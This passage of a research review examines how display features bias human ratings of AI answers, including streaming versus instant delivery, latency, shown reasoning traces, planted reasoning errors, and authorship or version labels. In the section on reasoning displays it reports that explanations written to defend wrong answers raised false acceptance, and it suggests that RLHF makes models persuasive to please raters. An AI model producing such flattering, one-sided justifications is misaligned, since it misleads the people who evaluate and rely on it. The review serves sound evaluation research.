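This comparison was not fully random, because a text had to appear as a new answer before the site could replay it, and it might be paired with a different opposing answer the second time. But the gap stayed at about 30 points when the researchers adjusted for the opposing model and the length of its answer. It was 28 points among the 44 texts that had been eligible for the draw every time they appeared, although this figure is much less certain with so few texts. The comparison rules out worse writing in the stored answers as the reason replays lost.

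Visitors could also attach labels to their votes. They were 21 points less likely to call a replay complete than the new answer beside it, 13 points more likely to call it superficial and 8 points more likely to call it incorrect. The differences were nearly the same when the researchers compared labels on identical texts. Appearing faster doesn't make a text less complete or less accurate, so the delivery must have caused at least some of these complaints.

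This looks like a halo effect, in which disliking how an answer arrived affected what people thought of its content. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that checkers marked irrelevant answers as factually wrong. But visitors chose the labels as they voted, and the labels were optional. Someone who had already decided against an answer may have picked "incorrect" to justify the vote without believing that any particular claim was false. Visitors may also have skimmed a block of text that appeared all at once, missed some of its points and sincerely judged it incomplete.

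### How far the result extends

The main estimate comes from only 1,005 decisive votes. The site could replay an answer only when someone repeated a request, so the sample consists of common questions, such as what the capital of France is, and exercises that many visitors copied word for word. The ten most frequent requests account for 62% of the eligible answers, and a single request for 19%. People who type an assigned question may care less about the answer than people who ask their own.

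The votes were spread more evenly across requests than the answers were. The request with the most votes accounted for only 6% of them, and leaving it out reduced the loss only slightly, to 24.3 points. Stored answers can be out of date, for example when someone asks for today's date, but the loss was still 24.7 points without such requests. The estimated loss was smaller and much less certain when one of the models displayed its reasoning.

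The penalty appeared with both short and long answers. It was 19 points when the two answers averaged under 300 characters and 48 points when they averaged over 1,500. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the penalty grows with length, and another test found no clear trend. They do make it unlikely that the penalty came only from short, nearly identical answers, such as two replies naming the capital of France, where a trivial difference might decide a visitor's vote. A penalty limited to such cases would be a poor guide to contests in which the answers really differ.

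The text moving on the other side of the screen explains part of the loss. Visitors could give any answer a thumbs-up, and when both answers were new, they did so for 5.6% of them. For the same model and request, the rate was 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay, when no text was moving, and 3.0 points lower for a replay beside a new answer, when visitors could watch the other model write.

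The result also depends on what people are used to. Nearly every chatbot streams its answers, so a full page of text that appears suddenly may look like a stock reply or a fault. If instant answers became common, the penalty might shrink. The study is therefore weak evidence about how people would judge two equally familiar ways of delivering an answer.

### Credit for effort or easier reading

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the penalty. Visitors may have given streamed answers credit for the work they seemed to involve, or streamed text may be easier to follow because it sets a pace and holds the reader's attention. The votes cannot distinguish between these explanations because a replay removed both the visible work and the gradual pace.

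A laboratory experiment gives some support to the second explanation. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine that they were writing a story or a business document with the help of an AI tool. The tool added prepared passages to the text in five display styles, and the researchers paired passages with styles at random. After each passage, participants rated how comfortable it had been to read and how good it was. These are the average ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2:

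| Display style | Words per minute | Reading comfort | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 160 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Medium | 600 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| Fast | 6,000 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Backwards | 600 | −0.10 | 0.67 |
| Random order | 600 | −0.31 | 0.61 |

The researchers had predicted that quality ratings would not differ, but the medium speed, slightly faster than most people read, scored highest on both measures. The slow display took almost four times as long as the medium one but scored lower on quality. The backwards and random displays took as long as the medium one and also scored lower. Both results suggest that ease of reading mattered more than time.

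The evidence is far from conclusive. Some participants thought the backwards and random displays looked like errors, which could lower a rating for reasons unrelated to reading. Participants also rated comfort immediately before quality, which may have led them to mark down text they had just called uncomfortable. Some did take the display as a sign of effort. One wrote that slow text gave the illusion of a computer using more power, which made the answer seem more accurate.

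The effect on quality was also much smaller than the one on Compar:IA. Display style accounted for about 2% of the variation in quality ratings, compared with 19% of the variation in comfort ratings. The medium and fast displays differed by 0.14 points, while individual ratings typically varied by about 0.8 points around their average. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a medium-speed passage would be higher than one of a fast passage only about 55% of the time, whereas new answers on Compar:IA beat replays 78% of the time. Seeing both answers side by side may make a difference in delivery more obvious, and having to choose between them can turn a slight preference into a win.

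Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could show whether readers prefer gradual text because they give credit for effort or because it is easier to read. Everyone would receive the same answer over the same length of time, but some would see it appear at a readable pace and others would see most of it arrive in a final burst. The researchers would tell half the readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model does. If this weakened the preference for gradual text without changing reading comfort, readers had probably been giving credit for effort. If the preference survived, easier reading would be the better explanation. Before asking for an overall judgement, the researchers would also ask how likely a specific claim in the answer was to be true, to learn whether delivery changes what people believe or only the reasons they give for a vote.

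Both explanations differ somewhat from being impressed by skill, because a slow writer may look careful without looking capable, and an instant answer may look brilliant but careless. The replay result counts against the idea that raters reward whatever makes a system look fast and powerful, because the faster display lost heavily. But nobody asked the visitors how capable either model seemed. Some may have taken the streaming text as a sign of real computation and the replay as a sign that no model was running.

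### Waiting for the first word and for the last

If people reward visible effort, they might also reward a system that takes longer. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 American adults who regularly used AI assistants. Each participant used a chatbot for three tasks, such as writing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend. The chatbot always used GPT-4o, but it waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before displaying the first word. The rest of the text then appeared at the same steady pace for everyone.

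On a seven-point scale, participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9-second waits and 6.11 after 20-second waits. They also rated answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 compared with 6.19). The length of the wait did not reliably change ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, trustworthiness or how well the answers met expectations.

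Perceived thoughtfulness is closer to impressiveness than anything Chen and colleagues measured, so this experiment bears more directly on whether people credit a system with more ability than it has shown. But the evidence is modest. When researchers test seven ratings, one may well differ by chance. A common correction for this would require a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the wait had no effect) below about 0.007. The result for thoughtfulness, at 0.007, is roughly at that threshold, and the result for usefulness, at 0.028, would not meet it.

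Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. This rule allowed 0.4 seconds of extra delay in the 2-second group but 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so people with slow connections were more likely to be excluded from the 2-second group. That could have made the groups less comparable.

Some participants' own accounts fit the idea of credit for effort. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing, about 45% said it had made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical problem. Those who denied any effect may still have been affected, as the students in Nisbett and Wilson's study were.

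On Compar:IA, by contrast, longer waits did not make voters favor an answer. Chen and colleagues examined 80,205 decisive votes between pairs of new, streamed answers. They measured how much longer each answer took than usual for its model and length. Slow and fast answers might still differ in content, so they used delays caused by congestion. If a model was answering everyone else slowly on a given day, it would probably answer the next visitor slowly too, for reasons unrelated to that visitor's request.

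Doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by about −2 percentage points (95% range −5.4 to +1.4). This rules out a large benefit from slowness, but not a small benefit or a moderate penalty. Another version of the analysis found a penalty. By comparison, an answer with 2.7 times as much text as its rival won about 14 percentage points more often.

Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, whereas in the other study congestion could slow an answer at any point up to its last word, and the median answer in this part of the data took 20 seconds to finish. Once text is appearing, the rater can already see the system working, and a slower pace adds no new sign of effort. Similarly, displaying the work on Buell and Norton's travel site raised how much people valued the site, but making them watch for longer did not. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the credit for waiting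 also stopped growing after 9 seconds.

Compar:IA's layout may explain even more of the difference. The site displays neither answer until both models have started, so a model that is slow to produce its first word delays both answers. Visitors can't easily tell which model caused the wait, so they can't give it credit for thinking. The shared start also means that a replay paired with a new answer could not have lost by starting too soon. The replay differed from the new answer by finishing almost immediately.

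There are other possible reasons. Tan and colleagues' participants rated one chatbot on thoughtfulness, and people can find an answer more thoughtful without preferring it to another. The participants also had no rival answer to read while they waited. On Compar:IA, some visitors may have taken slowness as a sign of care while others found it irritating, and these reactions could cancel out in the votes.

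Visitors did show some irritation in what they did next. When their first pair of answers took twice as long as usual, they were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from an average of 23%. Most of this drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Chen and colleagues similarly found that users were less likely to continue after a slow reply, using about 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Preference votes can miss this effect entirely, because a delay that affects both answers equally gives the visitor no reason to choose one over the other.

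## Showing raters the model's reasoning

Many models write intermediate text before they answer, and some chatbots display this text, or a version of it, beside the answer. Displayed reasoning can expose a mistake that raters would miss if they saw only the answer, but it can also make the system seem competent.

### What raters see

Researchers call the text a model generates before its final answer a reasoning trace. A rater may see the trace itself, a summary of it, or an explanation the model writes after the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gives an example of each for the same calculus problem. The trace applies a rule about symmetric functions, includes a doubt about whether the rule is always valid, derives it again, and ends with how to format the answer. The summary keeps the main steps but omits the doubts.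 The later explanation is a tidy proof. According to the paper, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries instead of full traces.

None of these texts is necessarily a faithful record of how the model computed its answer. A trace is text that the model produces on the way to an answer, and Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached correct answers after traces that meant nothing to a reader. A summary inherits any unfaithfulness in the trace and may also make a weak step look sound. A later explanation may have no connection with the original computation. In their study, DeepSeek R1 answered the problems, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, was told to explain why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

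An unfaithful trace can still help a rater. If its steps form a valid argument, the answer follows from them, regardless of how the model found it. The trace's value for ratings depends on whether people can tell a valid argument from one that only looks valid.

Showing raters the model's reasoning could plausibly reduce this bias or increase it. Raters who see the working, not just the final number, may notice a mistake in it. But raters who can't follow a page of fluent algebra may take it as evidence that the answer is right because it looks like an expert's work. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), participants in a fact-checking study said they used the model's reasoning mainly to audit its outputs and decide how far to trust them. Sun and colleagues conclude that poorly designed reasoning displays can help people make decisions and still leave them with too much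 or too little trust.

### Accepting wrong answers

Palod and colleagues tested this on problems that their participants would struggle to solve. They recruited 125 high-school graduates through Prolific and showed each of them R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were correct. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 each time they were right.

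The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25, which differed in what appeared beside the answer. The table gives the share of correct and wrong answers that each group accepted, and the gap between the two in percentage points:

| Beside the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
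| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

People who saw a trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the correct answers than people who saw the answer alone, but almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that traces, like one-sided explanations, make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw one-sided explanations did accept slightly more wrong answers. Palod and colleagues suspect that such explanations persuade because RLHF trains models to satisfy people.

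Raters who saw arguments for and against an answer approved the fewest wrong answers, but those who saw the full reasoning trace were equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The two groups differed mainly in how readily they approved answers. The better display therefore depends on whether accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

All of these differences are uncertain because each rate is based on about 100 judgements. The 7-point drop in false approvals when raters saw arguments for and against, rather than the answer alone, could easily be chance. The 15-point rise in accepted correct answers is harder to dismiss as chance, but it comes from groups of only 25 people who each made four such judgements.

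Some arguments against an answer also described possible mistakes instead of criticizing the answer itself. For the calculus problem, which R1 had solved correctly, the argument against the solution lists mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but points to none in the solution. This group still accepted more correct answers than the group that saw only answers, which should not have happened if such lists had only made raters warier.

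After each judgement, participants who had seen reasoning said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for one-sided explanations and 56.5% for real traces. The explanations came from a model that had not produced the answers, so participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to how the answers were produced.

The perceived helpfulness of a trace was also a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they called its trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they did not. About 55% of the answers with "helpful" traces were correct, compared with about 44% of the others (calculated from the paper's figures). Perceived helpfulness was thus only weakly related to correctness, with a gap of about 11 points, compared with 51 points for acceptance. Participants rated helpfulness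 after judging the answer, so some of the gap in acceptance may exist because they called a trace helpful when they had already accepted its conclusion.

Reasoning traces seemed to help most when participants said they could not solve a problem. In those cases, they judged 58.9% of answers accurately with a trace and 46.7% without one. When they said they knew the solution immediately, they did better with the answer alone (80.0%) than with a trace (63.6%). This comparison probably rests on very few judgements, because the researchers had chosen problems that participants were unlikely to know how to solve.

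### Errors planted in the reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning instead of relying on a model's own mistakes. They showed each of 800 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a verdict. For each situation, they prepared one verdict that matched the label in a published benchmark and one that contradicted it.

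The researchers had GPT-4V write reasoning without errors, then edited much of it. Some versions left out a step the verdict depended on. Others contradicted an earlier statement or described a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

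| Planted error | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants failed to notice most of the missing steps. A reader can point to a contradiction but has to infer that a premise is absent. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some omitted steps may have seemed too obvious to state, in which case participants who reported no error were not being careless. Missing steps are also common outside the experiment. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 examine the unedited reasoning of six models, it found missing steps in roughly 56–68% of cases.

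Participants' trust was more closely related to whether they agreed with the verdict than to whether the reasoning was sound. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.82, but the comparison between verdicts is better evidence because the researchers controlled which verdict each participant saw. When the reasoning had no errors, average trust was 4.45 if the verdict matched the benchmark and 1.97 if it did not. When the reasoning included an invented detail but the verdict matched, average trust was 3.02. People therefore trusted a flawed argument for a verdict most of them shared more than an error-free argument for one most of them rejected.

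People were asked whether to trust the system with similar cases, and a verdict that seems wrong is a good reason not to. A reader who is sure that a conclusion is false may also infer that the argument has a flaw somewhere. Among people who saw error-free reasoning, 4% reported an error when the verdict matched the benchmark, compared with 27% when it contradicted the benchmark.

However, disagreement made people more likely to report errors without making them better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. With a contradicting verdict, reports of planted errors rose by 17 to 27 points, depending on the type of error, but false reports of errors in error-free reasoning also rose by 23 points.

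People did respond to errors they noticed. Those who reported an error in flawed reasoning gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who missed it. The second figure is close to the 3.23 average for reasoning with no planted error. This suggests that the main problem was people missing the error, rather than seeing it and approving anyway. But the researchers could not assign people to notice errors, and people who already distrusted the system may have been more likely to report one.

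The researchers also varied how certain the reasoning sounded, using words such as "might" or "definitely". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged versions, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. This resembles Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowd raters marked fewer errors in authoritative answers. The averages appear to include reasoning with no planted error, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms, although the effect was largest for missing steps. Trust hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively, though one might expect it to rise if confident wording made the system seem more skilled. The wording may instead have given readers fewer prompts to stop and check.

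### Layouts that help raters find errors

The layout of a model's reasoning can make it easier or harder to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six layouts with 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual research and logic problems in all six layouts, and the researchers kept only the 27 problems that it solved correctly every time. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Each participant looked for errors in all six versions of one problem, only some of which contained one.

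| Layout | Preferred overall | False alarms | Located the error | Would rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Steps chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of sub-questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

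Participants did best on both measures with plain step-by-step reasoning, finding almost every planted error and seldom reporting errors that were not there. They liked solutions that began with a plan most, but were much worse at locating errors in them. A plan can make a solution look well organised, but it adds text that contains nothing to check yet.

Lim and colleagues emphasise this mismatch between preference and performance, but the evidence for it is thin. The planned layout led plain steps by only two people (26% to 22%). The false-alarm rates rest on about 25 responses each, so the difference between the best and worst layouts could come down to three responses. Participants were also roughly right about what helped them. They most often picked sub-questions as the best layout for locating errors, and that layout ranked second when they were tested on it.

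The difference in locating errors between plain steps and plans is much larger, but the layout may not be the only cause. Each layout came from a different prompt, so the wording, the length and the planted error's position also varied. Participants could also find an error by comparing one version of a problem with the other five, which raters ordinarily cannot do.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) varied only how the reasoning was displayed. They gave 125 people solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them to find the faulty step. Some read ordinary text. Others used one of three interactive versions, which broke the text into steps, presented it as simple code, or drew it as a graph linking each quantity to the next. The interactive versions also listed the numbers from the problem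 and gave each quantity its own colour.

People detected 85.6% of errors with the graph and 73.5% with the ordinary text. They were also slightly faster with the graph (57.9 seconds per question compared with 64.7) and preferred it, so a display that people like is not necessarily worse for checking reasoning. But because 450 of the 500 solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error, the experiment is a poor test of whether a display makes people suspicious of sound reasoning.

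Zhou and colleagues' graph and Lim and colleagues' plans are both more structured than plain text, but only the graph helped, likely because it shows where each number came from, which a person needs to know to check arithmetic. A rater can approve of a plan without checking whether the model carried it out correctly.

### When reasoning improves judgement

Displayed reasoning is most useful when raters can check its individual steps. They can do this with school arithmetic, where people found most of the planted errors even without special displays. Raters can't check a step that isn't shown, however. Asking them whether anything is missing might help them notice omissions, though Park and colleagues tried this only with AI models. Describing the types of error to look for raised the models' detection of missing steps from 31% under a general instruction to 79%, with no more false alarms.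 An instruction that focused on omissions raised detection to 90%, but the models then reported errors in half of the error-free reasoning.

Showing raters the model's reasoning can't improve their judgments much when the problems are easy. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of diagrams that summarise long traces, participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw trace and 16 or 17 of 18 with the diagrams. Most linked their trust to understanding how the model had reached the result, but some became more doubtful when the trace showed repeated hesitation and self-checking. A polished summary is likely to remove that hesitation, which may be a useful warning.

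Reasoning is more likely to raise approval without improving judgement when it was written to defend the answer, when it sounds certain, or when the rater already likes the conclusion. Seeing the steps does not necessarily hurt raters who cannot follow them, since Palod and colleagues' participants did somewhat better when shown traces for problems they could not solve. But they were paid for accuracy and knew that a wrong judgement would cost them money. Visitors to a public arena do not have this incentive to read a long trace closely.

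### Acceptance, trust and preference

These experiments mostly measured acceptance or trust rather than preference. Accepting an answer means judging it correct. Trust, as Park and colleagues measured it, is a willingness to let the system make similar judgements in future. A preference rating can reflect clarity, tone or completeness as well as correctness. A rater may accept two answers as correct and still prefer one, or prefer one of two answers they believe are wrong.

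If displayed reasoning made every answer look more convincing by the same amount, raters would score single answers higher, but their choices between two answers that both came with reasoning might not change. An answer with reasoning could gain an advantage over one without it, but acceptance rates alone don't measure the size of that advantage.

Some of the researchers asked about preference, but not between answers. Lim and colleagues' participants chose a layout, as did those who used the interactive displays. In *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025), workers chose between two traces written for the same question. Their choices show which reasoning they liked, but not whether seeing it changed their opinion of an answer. Tu, Ni and Bi come closer to testing that effect in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They found that displaying reasoning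 substantially changed judgements of whether an answer was true, but their judges were AI models.

A direct test would show people the same two answers and randomly display the reasoning for neither, one or both. Including some answers known to be wrong would show whether seeing the reasoning helps people choose the better answer or draws them to whichever answer comes with it. Raters should also be asked how capable each system seemed, which none of these studies did.

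## Telling raters how capable the system is, or who made the output

A label beside an answer can change what raters think of it, even if the text stays the same. Capability labels describe how advanced or new a system is, such as "the latest version" of a chatbot. Provenance labels identify who or what made the output, such as a poet or an AI program. Researchers can assign either kind at random, but most experiments on capability labels asked people to judge a system or their own performance with it rather than a particular answer.

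### "Old" and "new" versions of the same system

Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, asked 48 people to compare four pairs of products: two computer mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in cosmetic features, such as colour or font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers balanced which cosmetic version was labelled "new", as well as the order and position of the products, so that a preference for one colour would not look like a preference for new products.

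Up to 77% of participants (about 37 of 48) preferred the product labelled "new". The margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points, so the label clearly mattered for at least one pair, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

The label also affected ratings of the search engines, which were up to 7.1% higher for the "new" version. Chatbot ratings, however, followed each participant's preference more than the label, and people rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other one. They would probably do this even without labels, since people usually give higher scores to whatever they like better. The label may have affected the scores indirectly by changing which chatbot people preferred, but the 11.6% figure does not measure that.

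Participants also performed slightly better with some "new" products. They missed their target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse, and their error rates were up to 7.2% lower with the "new" keyboard. Perhaps they took more care with a product they expected to be good. If so, their higher opinion of the mouse would partly reflect making fewer mistakes with it, whereas a rater's expectations cannot improve an AI answer that is already finished.

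Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, which would have been easy after seeing "old" and "new" side by side in four comparisons. People who run such studies often compare their own invention with an older product. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell and colleagues in which participants favoured whichever of two identical options they thought the researcher had made.

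### Help from an AI that does not exist

A placebo is a sham treatment, such as a sugar pill, that can make patients feel better because they expect it to work. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a description of an AI system could have a similar effect. Participants had 45 seconds per puzzle to rearrange scrambled letters into English words.

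In the first experiment, the researchers told one group that they would get no assistance, and a second group that a program would make the puzzles easier after wrong answers and harder after correct ones. They told a third group that an AI would track their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and adjust the puzzles to their stress. Everyone actually got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

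The analysis covered 255 people who had understood the instructions. The group with the supposed error-based program had higher expectations of their performance than the group without assistance, and rated their performance higher afterwards. The supposed webcam AI had no reliable effect on either judgement. The three groups solved similar shares of the puzzles: 71% with the supposed error-based program, 68% with the supposed webcam AI and 71% without assistance.

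A description that sounds more advanced can be less persuasive. The webcam system sounded more sophisticated, but the simple rule did more to raise people's opinion of their performance. People may have understood how the rule could help them and doubted that a webcam could measure their stress.

The webcam AI did affect people's expectations and self-ratings in a second experiment, in which each person tried both conditions. The 75 people in the analysis attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed AI, which did nothing, and 40 without it. Half of them started with the AI. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it, but solved about 24 either way, so they had underestimated how well they would do alone. After finishing, they still rated their performance higher in the AI condition.

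A later experiment tried to produce the opposite effect. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, asked people to identify letters that appeared for about a twentieth of a second. About half of the 64 participants read that an AI system was reliable and had improved users' performance. The rest read that it was unreliable, had worsened performance and had increased stress. Everyone then did 200 trials with the AI supposedly on and 200 with it supposedly off.

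Both groups believed that the AI helped. When their estimates from before and after the task are averaged, they estimated 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. The description they had read made no clear difference. Unlike the puzzle solvers, they also did slightly better with the sham AI, responding in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1% of the letters right instead of 89.4%. The accuracy gain was between one and two letters in 200, far less than the twelve they had estimated.

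The warning failed partly because people did not pay attention to it. In a follow-up with 90 people, everyone read the negative description, but about half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant that the AI would make no difference, those who had to answer the questions rated its expected effect at 4.59, compared with 5.11 for the others. They also expected to get about the same number of letters right with and without the AI. Reading the description carefully made people expect less help from the AI, but did not make them expect it to hurt their performance.

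These experiments separate what people believe about a system from what it does for them, and the beliefs changed much more. The sham systems produced no output to rate, so the experiments cannot show whether raters would score a paragraph higher if they thought a stronger model wrote it. Ma and colleagues mention a somewhat closer result from Reeves and Nass's work in the 1990s, though it also concerns judgments of a machine rather than its output. People judged a television devoted to news as more trustworthy and competent than one that carried the same news but was labeled a generalist.

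### High expectations can lower a rating

Praising a system in advance can also lower its ratings. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which Michalco and colleagues showed people positive, neutral or negative ratings of a video game before they played it. Positive ratings led players to score the game higher if it lived up to them and to judge it more harshly if it did not.

The same could happen with AI outputs. A label that identifies a model as a company's best might raise its scores on ordinary requests and lower them when it makes an obvious mistake. Across many requests, the two effects could cancel out, and an experiment that found no average effect would miss the label's influence on individual ratings unless it analyzed good and bad answers separately.

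### Inferring ability from one answer

People also form expectations about a system from what they have seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule they follow the human generalization function. It gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after the person has seen how it answered another. Vafa and colleagues write this belief as

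b(x | x′, f)

where *f* is the model, *x′* is the question whose answer the person has seen, and *x* is the question they are making a prediction about. Subtracting the belief the person held beforehand, b(x | f), gives the effect of seeing that one answer.

The researchers asked people on Prolific how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. They then showed participants how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They did not name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections of tests for language models and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

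For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. Someone who sees a model answer a question about a television comedy learns little about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs in each round of the survey. They collected 18,972 examples in all.

Given two pairs of questions, only one of which had changed most people's estimates, the trained model picked that pair about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). For example, a mistake on an easy question made people doubt that the system could handle a hard one, whereas a correct answer to the easy question barely affected them.

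Because of this kind of inference, one impressive answer could raise the ratings of later ones. A user who has watched a chatbot solve a hard physics problem may assume that its next answer is also correct, and rate it highly if they cannot check it. This assumption is reasonable if the two tasks require skills that tend to go together, as they often do in people, but it misleads users when a model's abilities are uneven.

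Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user gives the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user sees the second model do multivariable calculus and trusts it with all mathematics. If the work is divided equally among the three subjects, the second model gets a third of it wrong. The second model is more capable, but it makes more errors in use because its successes led the user to expect too much.

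The researchers found similar failures in a real model, Meta's Llama 2 70B. It worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also correctly tracked footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but failed an almost identical one. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

To compare eight models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched what each model could do:

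score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers the question correctly and 0 if it does not, and *b* is the person's belief that it will. α sets the weight given to wrong answers. At α = 1, right and wrong answers count equally, which suits someone who would use the model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. Setting α = 99 suits someone who would use it only when at least 99% sure it is right. The researchers averaged the scores over 500 sampled pairs of questions and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

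With equal weights, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the worst, 0.466. At α = 99, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca 7B had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for that reversal is weak. At α = 99, almost all the weight falls on questions that the model gets wrong, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about those questions. That doubt was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, and the difference is too small to conclude much about larger models in general. More strikingly, for each of the eight models, people would be over 60% confident, on average, about questions that the model gets wrong. This figure comes from the trained model's predictions of people's beliefs, not from people who had watched each system at work. All eight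 models are also now old, and people's expectations may have changed with experience.

People in the survey predicted whether an unseen answer would be correct, but they didn't rate any answers. No one has shown how much such predictions affect the score people give after reading the answer.

### Attributing a poem to a poet or to an AI

Experiments on authorship labels resemble output rating more closely, because people read a text and then judge it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 696 people rated ten poems. Five were by poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and five were by ChatGPT 3.5 in the style of other poets. Porter and Machery told one randomly chosen group that each poem was by a named poet, told another that an AI program had written them all, and told a third nothing about the author.

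People who thought they were reading named poets rated the poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale (95% range roughly 0.6 to 1.0) than people who thought they were reading an AI. But the text of the poems mattered at least as much. In the group that knew nothing about the authors, the AI's poems averaged 5.30 and the poets' poems 4.18, a difference of 1.12 points.

The 0.81-point gap also mixes any bias against AI with the effect of the poet's reputation, because the human label named a known poet. A reader with nothing against AI may still think more highly of a poem because Dickinson supposedly wrote it. Separating these effects would have required another group who believed that an unknown person had written the poems.

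Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured readers' preferences both with and without labels. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same short story in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. For each of five styles, participants saw Queneau's passage, in Barbara Wright's English translation, next to GPT-4's, and chose the one that better matched the style.

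The 556 participants were randomly assigned to three groups. One group saw the passages without authors' names, one saw them with the correct names, and one saw them with GPT-4's and Queneau's names swapped.

| Labels | Chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

GPT-4's passages lost support when they were labeled as GPT-4's and gained it when they were labeled as Queneau's. Swapping the labels raised their share by 13.7 percentage points. In the Bradley-Terry model, this changes the difference between the two strengths by about 0.56, or nearly 100 points on the usual leaderboard scale.

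Queneau's fame may also have affected this result, because the two labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin later tried the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but only on AI judges.

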